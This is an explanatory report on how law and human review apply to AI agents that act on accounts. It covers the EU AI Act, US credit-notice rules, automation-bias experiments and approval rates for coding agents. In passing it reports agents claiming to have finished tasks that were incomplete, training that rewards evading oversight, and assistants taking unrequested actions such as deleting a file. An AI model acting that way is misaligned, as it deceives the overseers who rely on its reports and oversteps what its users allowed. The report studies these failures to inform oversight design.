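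In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic published an experiment in which its model Claude ran a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock competently, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them and lost money. In a later trial at the Wall Street Journal, the system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Today's agents are much more capable, but the example shows a problem with stop buttons. A single discount looks harmless, so an overseer might not realise until the end of the month that she should have pressed the button.

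Gardhouse and colleagues consider it naive to assume that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and then halt or reverse its actions. They say a kill switch works only if someone has specified in advance what should trigger it. This is a better objection to automatic shutdowns than to Article 14, which requires a button that a person can press at any time. But they also argue that rolling back an agent's work requires a safe earlier state, which may not exist after an irreversible action. That objection applies directly to payments and messages.

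They add that the company selling an agent often doesn't know enough about the model inside it. Under Article 14, that company should help overseers interpret outputs and detect failures, but the Act doesn't require model providers to tell it enough to do so. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lists loss of control as a risk but does not cover emergency stops.

Nannini and colleagues are more willing to work within the Act. They point out that its definition of an AI system already mentions "varying levels of autonomy" and "adaptiveness after deployment", so it covers agents. Because Article 14 ties oversight to risk and autonomy, the amount of human control can vary by action. The recruitment agent could schedule interviews by itself but hold every rejection until the morning. Under their proposal, only the steps that depend on a held action would wait, and the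 agent could continue its other work.

They also insist that providers enforce such limits by restricting the agent's tools, because the model may not follow a written instruction. They are cautious partly because training can reward a model for evading oversight, and partly because agents in a study by Shapira and colleagues reported completing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. An overseer who relied on these reports would not have known that the tasks were incomplete.

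Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot now comply with the AI Act if their behaviour changes in untraceable ways, but this depends on the kind of change. Choosing tools from a documented list is not a problem, because the provider can test that behaviour before selling the agent. Continued learning from users may count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. Their main concern is an agent that gradually finds new ways to combine its tools or builds up a memory that alters how it works. If the provider cannot detect such changes, it cannot show that the agent still behaves as it did when assessed. They recommend that providers save versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules at set intervals and compare its behaviour with the original assessment.

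Until December 2027, however, a company can sell a recruitment agent that changes in this way without breaching Article 14, though the GDPR and employment law still apply.

The two papers agree on much of the technical problem and differ mainly on the remedy. Because agents are hard to oversee, Gardhouse and colleagues want to change the regulation, while Nannini and colleagues want to change the agents or keep them off the market. For high-risk agents, Nannini and colleagues' view seems more persuasive. Product-safety law often keeps products off the market until their makers can show that they are safe, and an agent that nobody can reliably monitor or stop probably should not be rejecting job applicants.

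The criticism by Gardhouse and colleagues is stronger for agents that start outside the high-risk category. The Act requires only providers of high-risk systems to monitor their products after sale. If an AI office assistant gradually starts sorting job applications, the Act may not have required either the company that sold it or the company that uses it to watch for the change.

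## How do US adverse-action notices apply when an agent acts on an account?

No US federal law gives people a general right to have a human reconsider an automated decision. Instead, lenders must tell people about certain unfavourable decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 requires them to give reasons, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 requires them to disclose when a credit report contributed. Both duties apply whether a loan officer, a formula or an AI agent made the decision.

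### When a lender has to send a notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau implements it through Regulation B. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action* quotes the regulation's definition of adverse action in full. A lender takes adverse action if it refuses credit on roughly the terms requested, unless the applicant accepts a counteroffer, or if it refuses a requested credit increase. Closing an account or worsening its terms also counts, unless the lender does the same to all or nearly all accounts of that class. An agent that manages existing accounts will often close or change some accounts and not others, because its job is to pick out individual customers.

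These rules cover only credit. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B, defines credit as a right to defer payment of a debt. An ordinary checking account gives no such right, so if the man who sold his motorcycle had banked in the US, his bank would probably not have owed him an ECOA notice when its agent closed his account.

Regulation B also excludes some actions on credit accounts. A lender that closes an account need not send a notice if the customer is currently behind on payments, but it generally must if it acts because of a past delinquency. The regulation also excludes most refusals to authorise a purchase at the point of sale. The commentary's examples include a purchase that exceeds the credit limit, a card reported stolen, and heavy use in a short period that suggests fraud.

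Under the Federal Reserve's parallel version of Regulation B in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the point-of-sale exclusion does not cover a refusal that terminates that customer's account, changes it unfavourably, or denies an application for more credit.

A lender must notify an applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. For an existing account, the CFPB counts the 30 days from the adverse action, so the customer may not learn of it for a month. The notice need not contain the reasons. The lender may instead tell the customer that she can ask for them within 60 days, and it then has another 30 days to answer. If both sides use all their time, she gets the reasons 120 days after the agent acted.

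### Which reasons the lender must give

Under ECOA, a statement of reasons must contain the "specific reasons for the adverse action taken", as quoted in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B); Revocations or Unfavorable Changes to the Terms* (2022). The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* adds that these must be the principal reasons and must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. It advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The Court of Justice of the EU required considerably more explanation for CK, the woman refused a €10 phone contract.

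For credit scores, the commentary describes a way to select the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or for all applicants, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt compared with credit limits | 20 | 55 | 35 |
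| Length of credit history | 30 | 48 | 18 |
| Recent applications for credit | 40 | 44 | 4 |
| Income | 60 | 52 | None |

The lender would report the applicant's debt and credit history, and perhaps her recent applications.

An agent built on a language model has no credit-scoring points to compare. The commentary classes any system that does not meet its statistical criteria for credit scoring as "judgmental", the same category as loan officers. The reasons given for a judgmental decision must relate to the factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". If an agent decides alone, there is no such person, but the general rule about factors actually considered applies to every system, so the sensible reading is that the bank must identify what the agent relied on.

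That is still hard, because an agent may read a whole file and rely on two lines of it, and its written reasoning may leave out one of them. Rerunning the decision with altered data is probably the closest substitute for comparing points. The bank must also draw its reasons from the stage the customer failed, whether that was the initial credit score or a later judgmental assessment. If an agent moves back and forth between scores and documents, there may be no clear point at which she failed.

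Regulation B requires the lender to keep its information about an adverse action on a consumer's account for 25 months after the notice, about four times the AI Act's minimum period for logs.

### Credit reports and job applications

A lender must give the FCRA notice when it bases adverse action even partly on a consumer report (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). A consumer report is information about a person from a company that collects such data for others, typically a credit bureau. The notice must name the company, and the customer can then get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

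One letter can satisfy both the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but the duties are separate under the CFPB's commentary. Telling a customer that the bank used her credit report does not tell her what in the report led to the refusal, and the factors behind her score do not necessarily explain the bank's decision.

The disclosures a lender must make under the FCRA also depend on where it got its data. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a rental history, which carries different rights depending on how the lender obtained it. A bank that always buys the same report can write most of its notice in advance. An agent that chooses its own sources might buy a tenant-screening report for one customer and read a landlord's website for the next, so the bank would have to find out which source the agent used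 for each customer before sending a notice.

For jobs, the FCRA requires a notice before the employer acts. Suppose the supermarket chain's recruitment agent worked in the US and ordered background reports on its preferred candidates. If a report showed a theft conviction, the chain would have to send the candidate a copy and a written summary of their rights before rejecting them because of it. If the conviction belonged to someone else with the same name, the candidate could object while the job was still open. If the chain still rejected the candidate, it would have to send a second notice afterward.

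The FCRA's requirement that employers give candidates a copy of their screening report before rejecting them is a real but limited check. The act sets no waiting period between the copy and the rejection, though employers commonly allow about five business days. An agent that emailed the report and rejected the candidate a second later would defeat the rule's purpose, and a court would probably find a breach. But the employer does not have to answer an objection or hold the job open until the screening company corrects its report. For some transport jobs with remote applications, the employer may instead send a notice up to three business days after the rejection.

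The rule also applies only to consumer reports. If the agent ranks 600 applicants using only their CVs, the FCRA doesn't require the chain to give any of them a copy of anything, before or after the rejections.

### Withdrawn circulars and a changed regulation

Between 2022 and 2024, the CFPB published guidance on how these duties apply to algorithms and existing accounts. It withdrew 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025). The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the four documents in the lower rows of this table.

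| Source | Content | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA | Lenders must give specific reasons for adverse action | In force |
| FCRA | Users of consumer reports must send notices, in advance for most jobs | In force |
| Regulation B and its commentary | Deadlines, exclusions, and reasons that match the factors used | In force |
| Circular 2022-03 | A complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons | Withdrawn |
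| Circular 2023-03 | A lender may not use a standard reason from a sample form unless it is the real one | Withdrawn |
| Advisory opinion of May 2022 | ECOA also protects people who already have credit | Withdrawn |
| Circular 2024-06 | Scores that outside companies sell for hiring decisions can be consumer reports | Withdrawn |

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) interpreted ECOA, which contains no exception for decisions that are hard to explain. Although the circular is no longer in effect, a bank still breaks the law if its agent cuts credit limits for reasons nobody can identify.

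Much the same is true of the CFPB (2024) circular on sample forms, which describes forms with a checklist of the reasons lenders "most commonly consider" and a blank field for others. An agent filling in such a form might check the closest reason even if none fits. The commentary, which is still in force, requires an accurate reason.

Withdrawing the opinion on existing accounts gives lenders slightly more room to argue that existing customers aren't covered, because ECOA refers to "applicants". In a podcast by the law firm Troutman, Chris Willis recalled that customers had sued card issuers over notices after a reduced credit line or a closed account, and that the CFPB had filed briefs in some of the cases. His colleague Lori Sommerfield thought the opinion had not been "all that pivotal". That seems right, because ECOA itself defines adverse action to include revoking credit and changing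 the terms of an existing arrangement, and Regulation B expressly covers closures. Consumer lawyers can still cite the withdrawn documents, as NCLC advises, but only for the persuasiveness of their reasoning.

Changes to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists the main changes. The CFPB removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful if it harmed a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes removes the duty to send an adverse-action notice.

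The National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts challenged the new rule in federal court on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It is the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

### Three actions in 50 minutes

In this invented case, a woman has a credit card with an $8,000 limit. She owes $2,900 and has never missed a payment. Her bank has told its agent to reduce losses on cards and given it the tools to change limits, decline purchases and close accounts.

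At 10:00 on Monday 2 November 2026, the agent obtains her credit report. It lists a defaulted $14,000 loan that belongs to somebody with a similar name. The agent cuts her limit to $3,000. At 10:20 she tries to buy a plane ticket for $640, which would bring her balance to $3,540, and the agent declines the purchase. She tries three more times. At 10:50 the agent treats the repeated attempts as a sign of fraud and closes the account.

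| Action | Does it need a notice? | Deadline | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the limit | Yes, it worsens the terms for one customer | 2 December | Loan in default on her credit report |
| Declines the ticket | No, the purchase exceeded her limit | None | None |
| Closes the account | Yes, it is a termination | 2 December | Repeated purchase attempts that suggested fraud |

The bank can cover the limit and the closure in one letter, which must also name the credit bureau and disclose any credit score it used. Suspected fraud does not excuse the bank from explaining the closure, because the commentary's fraud example covers only refusals at the point of sale.

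The bank might reply that its card agreement allows it to lower limits at any time. The commentary partly supports this argument, since closing an account because the customer has left the service area is not adverse action if the agreement explicitly provides for it. But a general power to change limits is much less specific, and if it were enough, card issuers could avoid the notice duty by adding one sentence to their agreements.

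The stated reason for the closure can also be accurate and still mislead. The woman made repeated attempts only because the agent had cut her limit based on another person's debt. Under the commentary, the bank can list the attempts as a factor without explaining why she made them. She can probably work that out if the same letter also covers the limit cut, but less easily if the bank sends two letters a week apart.

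If the agent had instead left her limit at $8,000 and declined every purchase she attempted for a month, each refusal might look like an ordinary fraud check that needs no notice. Together, the refusals would have much the same effect as closing the account. A refusal that is itself a termination does require notice, and that exception should cover this case. But someone at the bank would first have to spot the pattern, and the agent would have no account closure to report.

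### What a notice can still do

The letter is most clearly useful for correcting errors. If it arrives on 2 December, the woman learns of the defaulted loan and disputes it with the credit bureau, which normally has 30 days to investigate. The debt should be gone from her report by early January, so the next lender doesn't repeat the mistake.

Her bank doesn't have to restore the limit or reopen the account, and neither Act entitles her to have an employee reconsider the case. If she had to borrow money and buy a later ticket for $910, she is also $270 worse off. The bank met its notice duties by sending an accurate letter on time, so she can't claim the $270 under them.

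But 30 days is only the maximum, and an agent that can cut a limit in seconds can send the notice just as fast. If she had agreed to electronic notices, an email at 10:00 could have prompted her to use another card at 10:20, and the agent might then have had no reason to close the account. US credit card rules already require 45 days' notice before an issuer charges a fee or penalty rate solely because a customer has exceeded a newly reduced limit, but they do not delay the reduction itself.

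Notices also help people detect discrimination, though one letter rarely proves it. Investigators can compare the stated reason with how the bank treated other customers. If the bank told Black customers that they had lost their credit because of a defaulted loan, but left white customers with similar defaults alone, the reason would look like a pretext. Since July, however, it has been harder to challenge an agent that applies the same criterion to everyone but hurts one group far more, because the effect alone no longer breaches Regulation B. In November, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS. A notice would list such a proxy as an ordinary reason, such as "length of employment".

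The duty to give reasons may do more good by changing how banks build and use agents than by informing customers afterwards. A bank that must explain every reduced limit has to either build an agent whose actions it can explain or not let the agent change limits. How strongly the duty deters banks from using agents they can't explain depends on enforcement. Customers can sue under ECOA, which caps punitive damages at $10,000 in an individual case. Most courts do not let customers sue over a missing FCRA adverse-action notice, which leaves enforcement of that duty to public agencies.

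The future of the CFPB, one of those agencies, is in dispute. In June 2026 an appeals court blocked the Trump administration's attempt to dismiss nearly two-thirds of its staff (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). Even if the agency keeps its staff, it might not pursue banks over their adverse-action letters.

### Bank supervisors turn to agents

Federal banking agencies excluded agentic AI from their guidance for much of 2026, while state attorneys general urged Congress to do the opposite, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). Six weeks after that report, on 4 November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, changed direction and announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), titled after the administration's new term for AI in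 general. The framework covers agents and lists credit decisions, payments and fraud detection among their uses (OCC, 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists factors examiners may consider, including an action's consequences, whether the bank can reverse it, and how much autonomy the agent has. The framework also distinguishes between a human who approves an action before the agent takes it and one who monitors the agent and can step in. An examiner could reasonably ask why the card customer's bank let its agent close accounts without either kind of oversight.

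The bank could respond that it was not required to act differently. The framework creates no enforceable requirements and leaves existing legal duties, including those on notices, unchanged. It acknowledges, though, that an agent's speed and opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks this leaves borrowers unprotected. Its AI director, Evan LeFlore, asked "how can a bank claim its processes are credible?" if it cannot explain a refusal. *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. ECOA already provides most of that, although a lender may wait until the customer asks. Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended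 AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks there will have to show customers the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or new account.

Better Markets' other proposal, independent audits of lending models, would add more to federal law. An auditor who examined a thousand reduced credit limits could find that the agent was confusing people with similar names, which a customer could not tell from a single letter.

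## Does human review work, before or after the action?

Human review after a decision corrects many mistakes, but only for people who complain. Review before a decision could prevent the harm, but reviewers often approve whatever the software proposes. Most of the evidence comes from content moderation, hiring and coding. There is little evidence on agents that close accounts or send payments, so conclusions about these agents rest partly on analogy.

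### What happens when users appeal

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, has probably produced the largest set of figures on after-the-fact review. If a platform removes a post, hides it from other users or suspends an account, Article 17 requires the platform to give the user specific reasons no later than the day of the restriction, and to say whether it used automated means. Under Article 20, all but the smallest platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months afterwards. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, so platforms can't leave them to software alone.

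Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified independent body. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*, these bodies hear cases about removed posts, suspended accounts, and posts that a platform refused to take down. In all these cases the review comes after the platform's decision.

Users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The figures don't separate automated removals from those made by people. Independent bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision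 in 52% of the cases they closed. Users filed an average of about 41 million internal complaints every six months, so hardly any disputes reached an independent reviewer.

Other reversal rates are similarly high. Automattic, which owns WordPress.com and Tumblr, granted 42% of 8,288 user appeals in the second half of 2025. Courthouse News reports that Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, reviewed more than 1,400 refusals to remove reported hate speech and overturned 70% of them. The posts in those cases had stayed online during the dispute, and the reversals could not undo their effect on people who had already read them.

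The reversals show that later review can correct a very large number of mistakes, but they are much weaker evidence of how many mistakes there were. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, users contest 50 of the removals, and the platform reverses 15. The reversal rate is 30%, but nobody has rechecked the other 950 removals. If 2% of those were wrong, the platform made 34 mistakes in total, and if 30% were wrong, it made 300.

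A low contest rate is consistent with either number. Some users don't complain because they know they broke the rules, and a spammer with 5,000 fake accounts has little reason to appeal. Others don't read the notice, don't expect to win, or no longer care about the post by the time they could get it back. The Commission's announcement doesn't give the total number of moderation decisions, so the contest rate can't be calculated from it. A low rate does show that review on request needs relatively few staff.

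Later review also works better for content moderation than for most agent actions. A platform can keep a copy of a removed post and put it back, but a bank can't reverse a payment in the same way. Even a restored post can come too late to be of much use, for example if it announced a demonstration on Saturday and goes back up on Monday.

### Experiments on automation bias

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine's output, undermines human oversight in hiring and lending. They first had 528 members of the public do sums for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and a "fair" one that did not.

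The researchers then asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of these applicants, with advice from the generic AI, the fair AI or neither. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well. The researchers warned those using the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent its discrimination. The generic AI was also more accurate on the training data, at about 92% against 85%, so participants paid by results may have had a reason to follow it. But many real recruiters have the same incentive, and participants said in interviews that they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Some also overrode the fair AI in line with their own prejudices. The European Commission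 (2025), whose researchers ran the experiment, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

The effect was larger in an American experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). Across 1,526 scenarios, 528 people had up to four minutes each time to read five CVs and pick three candidates for interview. Without AI, or with an unbiased AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The researchers had deliberately made the candidates about equally qualified, so accepting the AI's choice did not mean picking somebody visibly worse. A reviewer could therefore detect the discrimination only in the totals, not in any single decision.

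Expertise helps reviewers catch AI errors, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

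Even a small amount of extra work can make human review less effective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took more effort. Software for approving an agent's actions often creates the same problem by requiring a reason for a refusal but only one click for an approval.

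The evidence on whether people rely too much on AI advice is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four all involved experts doing tasks from their own field, whereas several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the result and were paid to finish quickly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that both US military cadets and the general public rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

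But those participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. Somebody who approves an agent's request normally sees the agent's proposal first and may never form an independent view. A reviewer who rejects good advice isn't much of a safeguard either. The survey's point about experts is the more serious objection, and it gives some hope for review by a fraud officer who knows the work and has time to do it, but less for review by a manager with hundreds of files to clear in a morning.

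### Why awareness of the bias is a weak remedy

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*) believe this is the first rule of EU law to mention a cognitive bias, and they identify two main problems with it.

The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, even though the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. A provider can redesign a misleading screen, but it can't give a bank's reviewers more time or stop a manager from criticising anyone who slows down the queue. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's division of responsibility therefore doesn't match the causes of automation bias. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring deployers to appoint competent overseers, but competent people still make more mistakes when rushed.

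The second problem is proving that a reviewer relied too heavily on an AI. A regulator has to know what the right decision would have been, and for many decisions nobody does. Two careful recruiters, for example, may disagree about the same applicant. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, and ask whether the Act should regulate the risk itself instead of awareness of it.

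A regulator could overcome part of the proof problem by examining many decisions together, or by testing reviewers with cases whose correct answer is known. The experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues doesn't directly test Article 14, because its warning concerned the AI's discrimination, not the reviewers' own bias. Still, even with the warning, the professionals were no less likely to follow the discriminatory AI than others were to follow the fair one.

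### Employers who thought people were deciding

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* gives some indication of how companies organise review in practice, which experiments can't show. It draws on evidence from more than 30 employers that spoke to the UK regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. Its main finding was that many of them were "likely relying on solely automated decisions". When the ICO announced the report on 31 March 2026, in *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process*, it called on businesses to review their own practices.

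Most of the employers believed their tools only supported decisions. Typically, a tool scored each applicant and a hiring manager used a dashboard to choose who went to the next stage. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the tool labels applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everybody, but she reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones and barely glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button herself.

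The people who most need a review are therefore the least likely to get one. The employer will probably discover at interview that the tool wrongly scored an applicant as green, but it never learns about those wrongly scored as red, because they don't get that far.

The volume of applications explains much of this. The ICO's *Key findings* give the example of a company with about 10,000 applicants for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. At five minutes each, reading every application would take 833 hours, or more than 20 weeks for one person working 40 hours a week. The company asks everyone who meets the basic requirements to complete a personality assessment, which it believes helps recruiters judge people without relevant experience fairly.

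Because employers did not think they were making automated decisions, they had not put the safeguards for such decisions in place and did not properly tell applicants what was happening. But many had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection and asking for a person to look at it. The ICO calls these procedures a good basis to build on.

The employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO stresses that the exercise was neither an audit nor an investigation. It examined procedures, not outcomes, so it does not show how many applicants were turned down for jobs they should have got. Employers with poor practices may also have declined to take part, so practices overall may be worse than those the ICO saw. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

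### How often people approve an agent's requests

The best figures on approval before an action come from coding agents, because many of them ask the user before they run a command or change a file. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Careful users could also produce that figure, because most requests are for routine commands. If 97 in every 100 were harmless, a fully attentive user would approve 97%. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

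There is reason to doubt the exact percentage. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing human approval with an automated check, which has been the default on several of its plans since August 2026. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the same artificial setting applied throughout. Anthropic also still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

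Many users turn approval requests off before they get tired of them. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the requests off. An earlier Anthropic study, covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* adds that this share rises to over 40% by about 750 sessions, while users interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns instead of 5%. Experienced users seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This can work well for code, which they can usually restore from an earlier version, but it works badly for email, which has already been sent by the time anyone objects.

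Developers describe themselves as more careful than these figures suggest. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or obtain higher privileges. Perhaps they do, but Anthropic's testers missed most of the commands that should have prompted this closer look.

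Review before the action can fail because the user has let the agent act without asking, or because the request doesn't include enough information for the user to meaningfully approve the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the request did not make clear what would happen, for example because it showed a short, ordinary-looking command that ran a much longer script.

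In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a technical background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, described in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of these seven. Many of those approvals were for the least worrying one, a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But 12 of 34 participants also let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

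Clearer descriptions therefore help only up to a point. The participants knew what the assistant was going to do and often thought it sounded useful. Some may have been right by their own standards, since the researcher decided which actions went too far. That justification doesn't apply when the agent acts on someone else's account, because the person who approves the action doesn't bear the loss.

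Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. They probably reject many of those plans because they prefer a different approach, not because they see a danger. Even so, the difference suggests that people pay more attention to one readable plan than to each command in a long series.

### How many reviewers a company would need

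Agents can easily act faster than people can carefully review their actions. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 5% of which significantly affect somebody, and a reviewer has six hours a day to read files. These numbers are invented, but the share of irreversible actions, 0.8%, comes from the earlier Anthropic study, as reported in gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026).

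Reviewers needed = actions reviewed per day × minutes per review ÷ 360

| Actions reviewed | Number per day | Reviewers at 8 seconds each | At 5 minutes | At 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 3.7 | 139 | 417 |
| Significant (5%) | 500 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 20.8 |
| Irreversible (0.8%) | 80 | 0.03 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

Yan's participants spent 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or roughly eight seconds each. At that speed, four employees could approve everything the agents do, and the company could truthfully say that a person had approved every action. If each review took five minutes, about enough to read a short file, the company would need 139 people and would probably give up on using agents.

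Reviewing only the irreversible actions cuts the number of reviewers to one or two. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) separates changes that are easy to undo, such as a draft or a pending record, from those that are hard to undo, such as a payment or a final submission. Whether an action belongs in the second group depends on the tool and how hard the action is to reverse in practice, not on who authorised it. A company can therefore list the actions that need review before the agent starts work. It can shorten the list by having the agent prepare payments that remain pending until someone releases them.

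The 0.8% figure would be far too low for some agents. If 10% of a bank agent's actions were irreversible and each took five minutes to review, the bank would need about 14 reviewers. Agents also work at night, so the bank would have to pay for a night shift or make some customers wait until morning.

A more serious difficulty is that an action can be significant without being irreversible. Even if all 80 irreversible actions were also significant, 420 significant actions a day would take effect without anyone checking them. Uber's temporary suspensions would have been among them, because Uber could restore an account in moments. Reviewing both groups would mean checking at most 580 actions a day, which would take about eight people at five minutes per action. That seems affordable for a business with 10,000 automated actions a day.

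Later review would take even less staff time. If 3% of the people affected by the 500 significant actions complained, and each complaint took 15 minutes, one employee could handle all 15 complaints with time left over. It would take less time because nobody would read the other 485 people's cases.

Having enough reviewers doesn't guarantee that they catch mistakes. If two of the 80 irreversible actions each day are mistakes, a reviewer who did no better than Anthropic's testers would approve about seven of the eight mistakes made every four days. A reviewer with five minutes and a proper file should do better than one answering a pop-up in the middle of a coding task, but nobody has measured how much better for agents of this kind.

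A shorter queue doesn't automatically make people more careful either. Yan also let some participants set standing rules in advance, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. These participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among participants who were asked about every action. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first group saw only the requests their own rules referred to them. They may also have assumed that the rules had already dealt with the worst ones. Reviewers at a bank that sends them only irreversible actions could make the same assumption. The bank could check for this by occasionally including a payment it knows is wrong.

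## How are the EU and the UK changing their general rules on automated decisions?

The UK has replaced its general prohibition on significant automated decisions with permission subject to safeguards, while the EU is still negotiating. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. The member states have since returned to most of the old wording, but their spring drafts keep a change that would make it easier to automate decisions about contracts. That change could matter a good deal for AI agents, although nobody seems to have written it with agents in mind.

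### What has to be "necessary"

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision with serious effects if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person. On the looser reading, the contract only has to require a decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. A lender can't grant a loan without deciding whether to grant it, so every loan decision qualifies. On the stricter reading, the automation itself must be necessary, so a loan decision doesn't qualify if the lender's staff could have made it.

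EU regulators lean towards the stricter reading, since they ask whether a less intrusive method would work. This is awkward for a company that uses an agent, because an employee could do almost anything the agent does to a customer's account, only more slowly.

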